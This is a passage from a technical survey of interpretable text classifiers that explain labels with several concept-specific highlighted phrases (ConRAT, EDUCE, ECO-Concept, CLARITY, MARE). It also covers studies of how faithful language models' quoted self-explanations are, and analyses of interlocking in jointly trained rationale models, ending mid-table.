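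The two penalties also differ greatly in strength, although Antognini and Faltings give both a weight of 0.05. With ten concepts, the average cosine is at most 1, and it cannot fall below −1/9 because ten vectors cannot all point away from one another. The weighted diversity penalty therefore varies by less than 0.06. By the published formula, one pair of phrases that shares a single word adds 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 to the other penalty. Removing one shared word thus reduces the total penalty more than making all ten phrases as different as possible in meaning. The diversity penalty still has some effect, since the phrases matched human annotations less well when Antognini and Faltings removed it.

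Both penalties apply to every concept, regardless of its presence score. If they applied only to the concepts judged present, the model could avoid them by marking a single concept as present, which would turn ConRAT back into a model with one rationale. The drawback is that even when the text contains nothing relevant to a concept, the model still has to select words for it that no other concept uses.

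### Recognising a concept from its phrase

EDUCE's extra classifier receives a selected phrase and has to tell which concept selected it. Bouchacourt and Denoyer need no annotations for this because the model already knows where each phrase came from. The classifier multiplies the phrase's vector s by a set of learned weights and applies softmax, which gives a probability for each concept. The extra loss is

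concept loss = −Σ_c z_c log p(c | s_c)

where z_c is the presence score. If the classifier gives the right concept a probability of 0.8, the phrase adds 0.22. With ten concepts, a blind guess would add 2.30. Training adjusts both the classifier and the phrase selection, so each concept learns to select phrases that are easy to recognise as its own.

This loss compares phrases across the whole collection. It discourages a concept from selecting taste in one review and smell in the next, because such a concept would be hard to recognise. ConRAT's diversity penalty allows this inconsistency. EDUCE's word vectors stay fixed during training, so the model cannot make two similar phrases look different by changing how it represents them.

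EDUCE doesn't directly penalize shared words, and Bouchacourt and Denoyer note that several concepts can select the same phrase. If two concepts are both present and select the same phrase, the classifier's loss rises. Identical phrases have identical vectors, so the classifier can do no better than give each concept a probability of 0.5, which adds 0.69 to the loss for each one. But "thin and sour" and "sour, with a stale finish" have different vectors, so the classifier could learn to tell them apart, and the shared word would then add little to the loss.

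Unlike ConRAT's penalties, the concept loss counts only the concepts that are present, so the model can lower it by marking more concepts absent. Bouchacourt and Denoyer see this as an advantage because it keeps explanations short. The label loss limits how many concepts the model marks absent, since EDUCE gives every label the same probability when no concept is present.

The concepts were tested for distinctness by measuring how often a new classifier could identify the right concept for a phrase. The classifier was trained on some of the phrases that a trained model had selected, and tested on the rest. The table compares EDUCE with a version without the concept loss and another that only penalised the number of concepts present. All three had ten concepts. DBpedia is a collection of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, and AG News contains news articles in four.

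| Data | Training | Correct labels | Phrases traced to the right concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DBpedia | With concept loss | 97.0% | 82.4% |
| DBpedia | Without it | 97.4% | 25.9% |
| DBpedia | Penalty on number of concepts | 96.5% | 44% |
| AG News | With concept loss | 87.5% | 78% |
| AG News | Without it | 88.2% | 31.0% |
| AG News | Penalty on number of concepts | 86.3% | 56% |

The concept loss made the phrases far easier to tell apart and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the test favors EDUCE, because the new classifier does the same task EDUCE was trained for. The concepts are distinct by that standard, but people may still not see them as different topics.

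For example, Bouchacourt and Denoyer trained one of their models on beer reviews using both the aspect ratings and the overall rating, and a classifier identified the right concept for 92.8% of its phrases. But two of the concepts were both about how the beer feels. One selected phrases such as "creamy mouthfeel that" and the other selected phrases such as "mouthfeel is wonderful". The classifier may have separated them by wording, since one set describes textures and the other mostly gives opinions.

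### A loss that compares phrases with one another

Li, Antognini and Faltings (2022), in *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification*, also compare phrases across reviews, but without a separate classifier. They use a contrastive loss, which makes vectors from the same group more alike and vectors from different groups less alike. Each concept forms a group. A batch of N reviews contains K × N selections, and the loss is

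contrastive loss = −Σᵢ (1/N) Σⱼ log [ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ / τ) / Σₗ exp(zᵢ · zₗ / τ) ]

Here zᵢ is the vector for selection i, j covers the other selections made by the same concept, and l covers all selections except i. The fraction is large if zᵢ is much closer to zⱼ than to the rest.

If a taste phrase has a similarity of 0.8 to a taste phrase from another review, and the only other phrases are about look and smell, with similarities of 0.5 and 0.2, the fraction is 0.99 and the loss for this pair is 0.01. If the look concept wrongly selects a passage about taste, with a similarity of 0.85, the fraction falls to 0.33 and the loss rises to 1.11. The loss rises so much because Li, Antognini and Faltings set τ to 0.07, which magnifies small differences in similarity. The most similar phrase from the wrong concept then matters far more than all the distant ones.

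With five concepts and their batch size of 250, training compares each selection with 249 others from its own concept and 1,000 from the rest. This gives the model much more information to learn from than ConRAT's comparison within one review. But the model also learns the vectors used in these comparisons, so it could again lower the loss by changing the vectors instead of the phrases. Li, Antognini and Faltings prevent this in one part of a three-stage training procedure by freezing the network that computes the vectors.

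Like EDUCE's classifier, the contrastive loss takes its groups from the concept numbers, which have no meaning of their own, so any consistent way of dividing the text would satisfy it. For example, concepts that always selected the beginning, middle and end of a review might do well if those parts used different words. In beer reviews, where many people describe look, smell and taste in that order, this division would happen to match the topics fairly well.

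### Making concepts compete for each word

A model can also prevent overlap by dividing the words among the topics from the start. The Multi-Target Masker predicts ratings for several topics, such as taste and smell, and selects a passage for each. It gives every word a probability distribution over the topics plus an "irrelevant" option. For "sour", the distribution might be 0.6 for taste, 0.3 for smell and 0.1 for irrelevant. The probabilities add up to 1, so a higher probability for taste leaves less for the other options. Slot attention, which some designs built on pretrained language models use, also makes topics compete for words. Ordinary attention instead divides each topic's weight among the words, so several topics can concentrate on the same word.

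For each target, the Masker multiplies every word's vector by the word's probability for that target. A shared network processes the result, and the target's own classifier then predicts its rating. Each target therefore needs its own label in the training data. For example, the taste mask comes to pick out words about taste because the classifier that predicts the taste rating receives the words weighted by that mask.

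Without further constraints, Antognini and colleagues found that the masks focused on certain words and meant little. They added a term for length and another for continuity. The length term uses the average probability that a word is relevant to any target,

p_sel = (1/L) Σ (1 − probability of "irrelevant")

where L is the number of words. It is lowest when p_sel equals a value that the researchers choose, 0.15 for beer reviews. In the 30-word invented review, that corresponds to 4.5 words for all the targets together. The continuity term measures how much the distribution changes from one word to the next:

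p_dis = (1/L) Σ (total change in the probabilities) / (number of targets + 1)

If one word belongs entirely to look and the next entirely to smell, one probability falls by 1 and another rises by 1, a total change of 2. With four targets, this adds 2/5 = 0.4 before division by L. The term favours long passages on one topic and generalises Lei and colleagues' penalty for switches in a single mask. In one beer review that Antognini and colleagues show, the Masker's highlights change topic three times, while an attention model without these constraints produces highlights that change topic 56 times.

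To produce the explanation, the Masker assigns each word its most likely label, either a target or "irrelevant", so no word can appear in two highlights. But the highlights don't show everything the model used. With the distribution above, "sour" appears only under taste, although the smell classifier also received 0.3 of the word's vector. A word with 0.6 for irrelevant and 0.4 for taste would not appear at all but would still affect the taste prediction. ConRAT's phrases can overlap, but its predictor receives only the words in them.

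A model can combine competition with a single overall label. Li, Antognini and Faltings use a soft generator whose selections vary in length. In the longer of their two settings, every word belongs to one of five selections, so no two selections share a word. The contrastive loss encourages the selections to differ in meaning.

### When the phrases do not fit

ConRAT's penalties are soft, so they add to the loss without ruling anything out. At a weight of 0.05, one shared word between two phrases adds 0.1, so the overlap lowers the total loss if it reduces the prediction loss by more than that. The penalty grows quickly with larger overlaps. Two identical ten-word phrases add 2 × 10² × 0.05 = 10, far more than the prediction loss of 0.69 from giving two labels equal probability.

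But some overlaps are unavoidable. Ten full phrases of 20 words contain 200 words, while the beer reviews average 184, so in a review of average length at least 16 of the 200 must be repeats. Even if these overlaps are spread as evenly as possible, the penalty is 60, or 3 after weighting. The problem is worse in shorter reviews. In a review of 126 words, one standard deviation below the average, the phrases contain 74 words too many. With twenty concepts, they would contain 400 words, more than twice the length of an average review.

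Antognini and Faltings train more concepts than they need, then prune those that overlap. They measure the average overlap between each pair of concepts on the validation reviews, which are not used for training, and keep the concepts that overlap least with the others. They keep the same concepts for every review. Pruning makes the final explanation shorter and less repetitive, but the concepts still compete for space throughout training.

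The pruning rule depends only on shared words, not relevance. Suppose a model has five concepts and keeps three. Two select words about taste and share 80% of them. The other three select words about look, smell and where the reviewer bought the beer, and share none with any other concept. Each taste concept then has an average overlap of 20% with the other four, so pruning keeps the other three and removes both taste concepts, although one of them would have been useful. The rule would also keep two look concepts if one always selected the colour and the other the foam.

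When Antognini and Faltings increased the number of concepts from ten to twenty but still kept five, the phrases matched human annotations less well. They suggest that the concepts most useful for predicting the rating tend to overlap, so the five that overlap least may correspond less closely to the topics people recognise.

### Words that belong to two topics

Overlap is not always a fault. Antognini and colleagues give the example of a hotel review with the sentence "The room was large, clean, and close to the beach." The word "room" is relevant to the ratings for the room, its cleanliness and its location. If only "clean" were highlighted, the reader would not know what was clean.

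Fixed-length phrases work badly for this sentence. With ℓ = 5, ConRAT could select "The room was large, clean" and "and close to the beach", which use up all ten words. The first phrase covers both size and cleanliness, so a separate cleanliness concept has to reuse some of these words or select a phrase from elsewhere in the text. Within the sentence, the third phrase with the lowest penalty shares three words with one neighbour and two with the other, as "was large, clean, and close" does. Its penalty is 2 × (3² + 2²) = 26, or 1.3 after weighting, and it is hard to understand. Repeating "The room was large, clean" would be clearer, but the weighted penalty would be 2.5.

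The Multi-Target Masker can divide the word "room" among three targets, which Antognini and colleagues present as a reason for using probabilities. But a probability of one third for each target can mean either that the word is fully relevant to all three, or that it belongs to just one and the model cannot determine which. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the Masker cannot give "room" full weight for every target. Even when the probability is split, the explanation assigns the word to only one target. In an appendix on explanation length, Antognini and colleagues instead select every word whose probability for a target exceeds that target's threshold. A word can then appear under several targets, so the highlights are not guaranteed to stay separate.

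Hu and colleagues avoid part of the problem by penalising overlap only where it is a mistake. They used restaurant reviews in which people had already marked the topics of each sentence, and they marked by hand whether those topics shared words. The topics shared no words in about 85% of the sentences with several topics. They applied the penalty, which has nearly the same form as Lin and colleagues', only to these sentences. For the other sentences, they used a term that concentrates each topic's attention on a few words. For the complaint about service and food, the model correctly attended to "highly disappointed" for both topics.

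With these penalties, one model's accuracy at labelling opinions as positive, neutral or negative rose from 82.2% to 83.3% on one set of reviews and from 74.6% to 78.6% on another. So separation can help when the topics are separate. But the method needs annotations that ConRAT and EDUCE are designed to work without. The 85% figure also applies to single sentences. In a longer review, the writer may return to the food elsewhere, which would give a second concept a separate passage to select.

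*MARE* (Jiang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) drops the competition. It decides separately for each topic whether a word belongs to it, so "room" can count fully towards all three. It has terms for length and continuity but none against overlap, and it may select nothing for a topic that the text does not mention. Like the Masker, it learns from a separate label for each topic. To keep the topics apart, it lets two words exchange information only if they share a topic. However, a word that belongs to two topics could still carry information from one to the other through the network's layers.

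The beer reviews are a poor test of whether sharing words is useful. Antognini and colleagues describe each sentence as having one aspect label. If a taste concept and a feel concept both select "thin", the word can count as correct for only one of them. The usual scores therefore reward separation, even where sharing the word would make both phrases easier to understand.

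## Designs built on pretrained language models

EDUCE and ConRAT use recurrent networks that learn mostly from the labelled texts. Later designs start from a pretrained language model such as BERT, which has already learned about language from large collections of text. This helps accuracy but complicates the explanation. In each of BERT's layers, every word's vector takes in information from the other words. By the last layer, the vector for "sour" in the invented beer review can also reflect "I would not buy it again". A model that selects words after the last layer and predicts from their vectors may therefore use parts of the review that it doesn't highlight. ConRAT avoids this because its predictor processes each phrase separately.

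### ECO-Concept: concepts that a language model can describe

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) present ECO-Concept, which explains one label with 20 concepts, in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*. They argue that concepts learned without annotations, including ConRAT's, are often hard for people to understand, so they use a large language model in place of a human reader during training.

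ECO-Concept uses RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, to produce a vector for each word. Each concept has a prototype, a vector that starts out random and changes during training. Slot attention compares every prototype with every word:

A = φ((W_q C)(W_k X)ᵀ / √D)

Here C contains the prototypes, X contains the word vectors, D is the length of a vector, and W_q and W_k are learned weights. The function φ is a sparse softmax, which makes each word's weights add up to 1 across the concepts and gives most of the total to a few of them. For example, "sour" might have a weight of 0.8 for a concept about bad taste, 0.2 for one about sharp flavours and 0 for the rest.

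The classifier receives one number per concept, the sum of its weights over all the words in the text:

t_m = Σₗ A_m,ₗ and label scores = W t

Suppose the bad-taste concept has weights of 0.8 for "thin", 0.8 for "sour" and 0.9 for "stale", for a total of 2.5. If its weight for the negative label is 1.2, it adds 3.0 to the negative score, of which "sour" accounts for 0.96. This last step is as easy to check as EDUCE's, but as in EDUCE, praise and complaints about taste need separate concepts because the classifier receives only the totals. The totals also grow with the number of words, so a long complaint counts for more than a short one.

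Unlike the Multi-Target Masker, ECO-Concept has no "irrelevant" option, so its concepts must divide up all words, including ones like "with" and "a". This may be one reason some of its concepts have no clear meaning. Sun and colleagues tried between 10 and 50 concepts and found that a smaller share had a clear meaning when there were more than 20.

Two training terms shape the prototypes. Let u_m be the average of the word vectors in one text (after a learned transformation), weighted by concept m's attention. For each concept, training takes the k texts in the current batch where the concept is most active, and computes

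consistency loss = (1/M) Σ_m Σ ‖u_m − u′_m‖² / (k(k − 1))

distinctiveness loss = −Σ ‖ū_m − ū_m′‖² / (k(k − 1))

where M is the number of concepts. The first loss compares the same concept in different texts and is small if it selects similar content each time. The second compares the averages ū of different concepts and is low if they are far apart. Both ignore texts where a concept is only weakly active, so the concept could select something quite different there.

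The published settings seem to contain a sign error. The distinctiveness formula starts with a minus sign, and its weight in the total loss is also negative, at −0.01. As written, the two signs cancel, and training would reward concepts for being alike. Sun and colleagues probably applied only one of the minus signs, because removing this loss cut the share of distinct concepts on a set of restaurant reviews from 60% to 30%.

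After this first stage of training, the language model comes in. For each concept, GPT-4o receives the ten texts where the concept is most active, along with the weight of each word. It either summarises the concept in at most ten words or answers that it found no relation. GPT-4o mini then receives the summary and 100 other texts, and marks the words that fit. If the summary describes the concept well, the marks should resemble the concept's own weights. The mismatch becomes a third loss:

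comprehensibility loss = (1/M) Σ_m β_m × (average of ‖A_m − S_m‖² over the marked texts)

S_m contains the marks. β_m measures the concept's importance and equals the concept's average total multiplied by the sum of the absolute values of its weights in the classifier.

Suppose GPT-4o summarises a concept as "the beer's aroma". In "Smells faintly of caramel", the concept gives the words weights of 0.9, 0.2, 0 and 0.6, while GPT-4o mini marks "of" as 0 and the other words as 1. The mismatch is the sum of the squared differences, 0.01 + 0.64 + 0 + 0.16 = 0.81. If the concept also gives "sour" a weight of 0.5 and GPT-4o mini marks it 0, the mismatch rises to 1.06. With an importance of 3 and 20 concepts, an average mismatch of that size adds 0.16 to the loss. Training then raises the weight for "faintly" and lowers the weight for "sour". If GPT-4o found no relation, all the marks are 0, and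 training pushes all the concept's weights toward 0.

Sun and colleagues repeat the summaries after each round and freeze a concept once its meaning stops changing. This took at most three rounds. The finished classifier runs without the language model.

This procedure mainly improves plausibility, since the marks reflect what GPT-4o mini selected as relevant to a summary. Because it changes the weights that determine the label, the highlights still show what the last step used, but not what RoBERTa had already mixed into the word vectors.

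ECO-Concept also does not require the highlighted words to form an unbroken phrase. None of its losses favours neighbouring words, and the language model marks words one at a time, so a reader may see "thin", "sour" and "stale" in different shades, with gaps between them. Separate words are enough for a list of faults, but they work badly for "I would not buy it again". If the model highlights only "buy" and "again", the highlight suggests the opposite meaning, even though RoBERTa may have taken the "not" into account and chosen the right label. There is also no limit on the number of highlighted words, so the amount of reading varies from text to text.

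### CLARITY: one selection, many concepts

*Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) presents CLARITY, a model that separates the highlighted text from the concepts. It also explains a single label. CLARITY first selects part of the text, ideally one unbroken passage. It then combines the vectors of the selected words and computes a score between 0 and 1 for each concept. A classifier predicts the label from these scores. The model uses 50 concepts for film reviews and 200 for encyclopedia entries.

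Most of the terms in CLARITY's training loss resemble those in earlier models. Besides the prediction error, the loss includes the number of places where the mask switches on or off, as in Lei and colleagues' model. Another term keeps the selection close to a target length, usually 20% of the text, and the number of active concepts low. A diversity term has nearly the same form as Lin and colleagues' penalty, but CLARITY applies it to the weights that define the concepts.

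All the concepts share one mask, so readers can't tell which words activated which concept. Unlike with ConRAT, they therefore can't work out a concept's meaning from its phrases. The concepts have numbers instead of names, so a high score for "Concept 12" means little on its own.

The design lets users test a concept by setting its score to 0 or 1 and recomputing the label. Bailleux and colleagues say that users can also intervene on the selected words, but their intervention experiments change only concept scores. The results were discouraging. In four of five examples, changing any of the most active concepts had almost no effect on the prediction. In the fifth, every change put the probability of the positive label near 0, which Bailleux and colleagues call a complete reversal.

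The concepts carried much the same information. The ten most active were all active in exactly the same 20 examples. Concept 12 scored 0.87 or 0.88 whether the restaurant review was about food, service, ambience or noise. If ten concepts are always active together, changing one leaves the other nine unchanged. Bailleux and colleagues suggest that the concepts work like a group vote and that the diversity term may be too weak.

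The diversity term may also fail to make the concepts' scores different, because it only penalizes similar weights. Suppose two concepts have the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles and add nothing to the penalty. A passage with the features (3, 3) gives both concepts a score of σ(3) = 0.95, and one with (−3, −3) gives both a score of 0.05. If the two features always rise and fall together, the two scores do too.

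CLARITY has an optional skip connection that also passes RoBERTa's or BERT's output directly to the classifier. When it is on, the label no longer depends only on the concepts, so if a user changes a concept, the original information may still reach the classifier.

Another test shows that the unselected words matter. Bailleux and colleagues hid them and checked whether the label stayed the same:

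| Share of text selected | Restaurant reviews | Encyclopedia entries | Average over five datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 71% | 87% | 79% |
| 20% | 83% | 94% | 88% |
| 30% | 89% | 96% | 92% |

If the label depended only on the selected words, hiding the other words could change the label only by changing which words were selected. With 20% of the words selected, hiding the rest changed the label for 12% of texts on average. The restaurant reviews, which cover several topics, needed more text than the encyclopedia entries. This fits the idea that one short passage can't account for several opinions, although the restaurant task was also the hardest of the five. Adding a prompt such as "Focus on food quality:" raised the restaurant figure from 83% to 90%.

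The extra steps sacrifice little accuracy. With RoBERTa-large, CLARITY's accuracy was within one percentage point of the ordinary classifier's on each of the four datasets where Bailleux and colleagues compared them. A classifier can therefore be accurate even when its individual concepts mean very little.

### MARE: one selection for each label

MARE, by Jiang and colleagues, explains several labels by selecting text separately for each, as the Multi-Target Masker does. No direct successor seems to have appeared since 2024.

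MARE places one extra token per aspect in front of the text, and BERT uses each token to collect information about that aspect. To keep the aspects separate, the model computes a mask m with one row per aspect. For each pair of words, the product mᵀm gives the number of aspects that select both, and if that number is 0, the model blocks any exchange between the two words. In Jiang and colleagues' example, "good place" belongs to the location aspect and "bad service" to the service aspect, so "good" can interact with "place" but not with "bad".

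Jiang and colleagues replaced this strict separation in MARE with an earlier method, which prevents words from using deselected words but lets words from different aspects mix. The F1 score against human annotations fell from 92.5 to 69.4 for look and from 82.0 to 3.9 for feel.

However, MARE doesn't start removing words until layer 9 of BERT, and every word can interact with every other in the earlier layers. By the time the model removes a word, the vectors for the remaining words may already contain information from it, even if the F1 score is high.

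### Asking a language model to quote its reasons

The simplest approach, which needs no special design, is to give the invented review to a large language model and ask for a label with several quoted reasons. The output might be "negative", with the quotes "thin and sour" and "I would not buy it again". The quotes can be as long as necessary, and the user can ask about particular topics by name. But the answer contains no presence scores or weights, so the reader can't tell how much each quote affected the label.

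Researchers call a model's explanation of its own decision a self-explanation. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral. The models judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive, whether news articles contained signs of forced labour, and whether Wikipedia passages supported claims about the climate. The film review sentences were in English, Danish and Italian.

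In the first two tasks, the models answered first, and Brandl and Eberle asked for the supporting words only if the answer was correct. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how models explain wrong answers, the cases where someone checking a label most needs help.

Agreement with human annotators, measured by kappa, depended heavily on the task. For English film sentences, which averaged about 20 tokens (words or parts of words), kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. For news articles, which averaged 945 tokens, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.48. It was highest for excessive overtime, where words like "hours" identify the topic, and lowest for abuse of vulnerability, which has fewer clear keywords. For the climate claims, kappa was only 0.12 to 0.24, but the human annotators reached only 0.36 with one another, so the low scores partly reflect the difficulty of the task.

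Brandl and Eberle tested faithfulness in the film and forced-labour tasks by masking words step by step and recording how far the model's preference for its answer fell. They compared the quoted words with words selected by people and with two attribution methods, which use a trained model's internal calculations to estimate how much each word mattered. Masking the quoted words caused the steepest early drop, and overall the quoted words were at least as faithful as those selected by people.

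However, the steepest drop depended on the order of masking. At each step, Brandl and Eberle masked the quoted words that lowered the preference most. When they masked the same words in random order, the sharp drop disappeared. They sorted the human selections the same way, so that comparison is fair. The attribution methods were at a disadvantage because they had to rely on their own rankings, and they also gave much of their weight to formatting, such as the marker that opens the text. The experiment shows that the quotes contain some words that matter a lot to the model, but a reader doesn't know which ones.

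Quotes must also match the document's text. In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026), a language model had to decide whether a document supported or contradicted a statement, and quote its evidence. Before further training, all the quotes were verbatim in 59.7% of cases. Training the model on correct verdicts, without marked evidence, raised this to 72.9% and also improved agreement with human-marked passages. As with ConRAT, labels alone taught the model something about evidence. Part of that gain may come from better verdicts, though, since the model quotes nothing when it wrongly decides that the document doesn't mention the statement.

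Many newer models copy text almost perfectly. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models medical questions and required a quote from clinical guidelines for every claim. Claude Opus 5 gave a verbatim quote for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. Most of the other quotes partly supported their claims. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, Claude Opus 5's share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%, so the evidence was usually available, but the model had quoted too little of it or the wrong part. Another language model judged whether the quotes supported the claims. The task was answering questions, so the figures may differ for classification.

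A simple program can check whether a quote is verbatim, and a reader can often judge whether it supports the label, but neither check shows whether the model used the quote to choose the label.

### Whether the answer came from the quoted words

A language model processes the whole text before it produces a label or a quote. If the label comes first, the quotes can't have influenced it, although both may depend on the same words. If the quotes come first, they can influence the label, but so can everything else in the text. Unlike ConRAT's design, a prompt that asks for reasons doesn't limit the model to the words it quotes.

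Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, measured how closely the two are linked. Their models gave a label, copied evidence from the input and then wrote an explanation. Banerjee and colleagues hid the quoted words and checked whether the label changed. They also hid everything else and checked whether it stayed the same. These are versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that count changed labels instead of measuring probabilities. The results for English were:

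| Task | Model | Label changed without the quotes | Label unchanged with only the quotes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.7% | 31.2% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 37.8% |
| Does a text support a claim? | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.1% | 61.8% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 20.1% | 69.3% |
| Is a post hateful? | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1% | 30.1% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 75.4% | 22.7% |

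For hateful posts and pairs of sentences, hiding the quotes usually changed the label, but the quotes alone rarely produced the original label. For claims, the quotes alone were often enough, but hiding them seldom changed the label, so the rest of the text must have supported it too. The masking itself may have caused some of the changes, because the models don't normally process text full of gaps.

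The language of the explanation also affected the quotes. When Qwen2.5-7B explained its answers about pairs of Hindi sentences in Hindi, hiding the quotes changed the label in 71.9% of cases. When it explained them in English, still quoting the Hindi text, the figure fell to 46.1%, while accuracy barely changed (81.1% to 80.6%). In one example, a woman takes an umbrella because it is raining, and the model has to decide whether she used the umbrella because of the rain. With a Hindi explanation, it quoted both the rain and the taking of the umbrella, and hiding them changed the label. With an English explanation, it quoted only the rain, and hiding it did not change the label, so the explanation left out the phrase that probably decided the answer.

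Asking for evidence first can make an explanation more convincing but less faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to change a text as little as possible so that their own label would flip, then gave each model its edited text to see whether it did. When the models first had to identify the key evidence, their edits fell more often on words that people had marked but flipped the label less often. Larger models did better overall, with each doubling in size adding about 12 percentage points to the success rate. The largest had a little over 70 billion parameters.

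Stronger models do seem to know something about their own decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks such as predicting heart disease from a short description of a patient. Other language models then tried to predict each model's answer to a similar case, with and without its explanation. Mayne and colleagues measured the benefit as

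gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors that the explanations remove. For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from another model that gave the same answer, which suggests that they contain some self-knowledge. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models.

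GPT-5.2 gave one of the misleading explanations. Asked whether a car should kill four men or swerve into four women, it chose not to swerve and explained that it would avoid active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The study tested free-text explanations, so it doesn't show whether quotes alone would be as informative. A quote can point to the words "four women" but can't state a rule about when to swerve.

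Another difficulty is that asking for an explanation may change the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes this point in arguing that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations. A model asked for both a label and quotes may give a different label than it would if asked for the label alone.

A stricter design would call the language model twice, first to select several quotes and then to assign the label from them. As in the generator and predictor scheme, this guarantees that the second call uses nothing else from the text. However, the first call could still settle on a label and choose quotes to match, and accuracy might suffer. In the test by Banerjee and colleagues, Llama 3.1 gave the same label from its quotes alone for only 22.7% of the posts in the hate-speech task, but it had chosen those quotes to accompany an answer it had already given. A model instructed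 to select everything the second call would need might do better, probably by quoting more of the text.

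## Analysis of how joint training goes wrong

In EDUCE and ConRAT, the generator and the predictor start out untrained and learn the task from each other, whereas a large language model can already understand a quote when it has to label a text from it. Researchers have used mathematical arguments and experiments to find several ways in which this joint training can fail. Most of this work concerns models with a single rationale, so whether several concepts would help or make matters worse often has to be inferred.

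### How a poor selection becomes permanent

In *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe a problem they call interlocking. Once the predictor has adapted to poor phrases, better ones produce worse predictions, so training steers the generator back to the poor ones. Antognini later suspected interlocking in ConRAT's early experiments.

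The table applies their example losses to beer reviews, on the assumption that the taste phrase predicts the rating better than the look phrase does.

| | Predictor trained on taste phrases | Predictor trained on look phrases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generator selects taste | 1 | 10 |
| Generator selects look | 20 | 2 |

The best combination has a loss of 1. But if the generator and the predictor have both settled on look, the loss is 2. Switching only the generator to taste raises the loss to 10, and switching only the predictor raises it to 20.

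Changing the generator gradually doesn't help either. Let π be the probability that it selects the taste phrase. The average loss is then π + 20(1 − π) with the taste predictor and 10π + 2(1 − π) with the look predictor. Even if training always used the better predictor for the current π, the loss would rise before it fell:

| π | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
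| Taste predictor | 20 | 15.25 | 10.5 | 7.3 | 5.75 | 1 |
| Look predictor | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7.3 | 8 | 10 |
| Lower of the two | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7.3 | 5.75 | 1 |

A generator that starts below two-thirds can lower its loss in small steps only by selecting taste less often, until it never does.

Yu and colleagues prove that the loss always has this general shape. With any fixed predictor, the average loss is a straight line in π, because it is a weighted average of the losses on the two phrases. The lowest of several straight lines is a concave curve, one that bulges upwards, and its low points are at the ends. If L*(π) is the loss with the best predictor for π, then for any two settings π₁ and π₂ and any β between 0 and 1,

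L*(βπ₁ + (1 − β)π₂) ≥ βL*(π₁) + (1 − β)L*(π₂)

On the left, one predictor has to cope with both kinds of selection. On the right, each kind has its own specialist.

Concavity makes interlocking possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the look predictor had a loss of 1.5 on taste phrases instead of 10, selecting taste more often would lower the loss from the start. Interlocking therefore depends on how poorly the predictor performs on phrases it wasn't trained on.

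With several concepts, the same argument applies to each one while the others' selections stay fixed, so any of them can get stuck. But ConRAT scores all its phrases with the same network. If one concept selects taste phrases, the network learns to use them, so the penalty should be smaller when a second concept selects one. However, if four concepts already predict the label well, replacing a poor phrase selected by the fifth does little to improve the prediction. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger.

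To test how well joint training recovers from a bad start, Yu and colleagues first trained the predictor on only the opening sentence of each beer review, then started joint training to predict the smell rating. The opening sentence usually describes the beer's look, and it contained the annotated smell passage in only 0.5% of the test reviews. After 10 passes of this initial training, the model mostly recovered during joint training and selected the opening sentence in 14.5% of reviews. After 20 passes, it selected that sentence in 80.5% of reviews, and the F1 score of its explanations fell from 61.5 to 11.0. Accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 76.8%, so it was a poor indicator of how bad the explanations had become.

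Their remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor during training that receives every sentence, weighted by the generator's selection probabilities, so it can learn to use sentences the generator neglects. The generator learns from this second predictor, and another loss term keeps the two predictors' outputs close. On ordinary beer reviews, A2R raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 for smell and from 51.0 to 58.0 for feel. It made almost no difference for look, where Yu and colleagues had seen no severe interlocking. But A2R failed to escape interlocking when the task was to predict the feel rating and the predictor had first been trained for 20 passes on opening sentences. It still selected the opening sentence in 97% of those reviews.

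### Training in three stages

Li and colleagues, who introduced the contrastive loss for comparing phrases across reviews, designed a remedy for models with several concepts. It has three stages:

1. The generator and predictor train together on the rating and the contrastive loss.
2. A new generator replaces the old one and learns from the contrastive loss alone, while the predictor stays frozen.
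3. The new generator stays frozen while the predictor trains again on both losses.

The loss has to change in the second stage. If the rating still guided training, the new generator would learn to select look phrases again, because the frozen predictor works well only with those. The contrastive loss doesn't depend on the rating, so it can lead the generator to different phrases, and the predictor adapts to them in the third stage.

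Li and colleagues compared this procedure with ordinary joint training on the rating. They also trained a generator on the contrastive loss alone, without ratings. The table gives F1 scores against the human annotations. "Overall" refers to sentences that give a general verdict.

| Selections | Training | Accuracy | Mean F1 | Look | Smell | Feel | Taste | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
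| Short | Ordinary | 90.9% | 34.4 | 37.0 | 31.4 | 21.3 | 33.2 | 26.9 |
| Short | No ratings | – | 36.1 | 58.9 | 41.4 | 20.8 | 35.1 | 24.3 |
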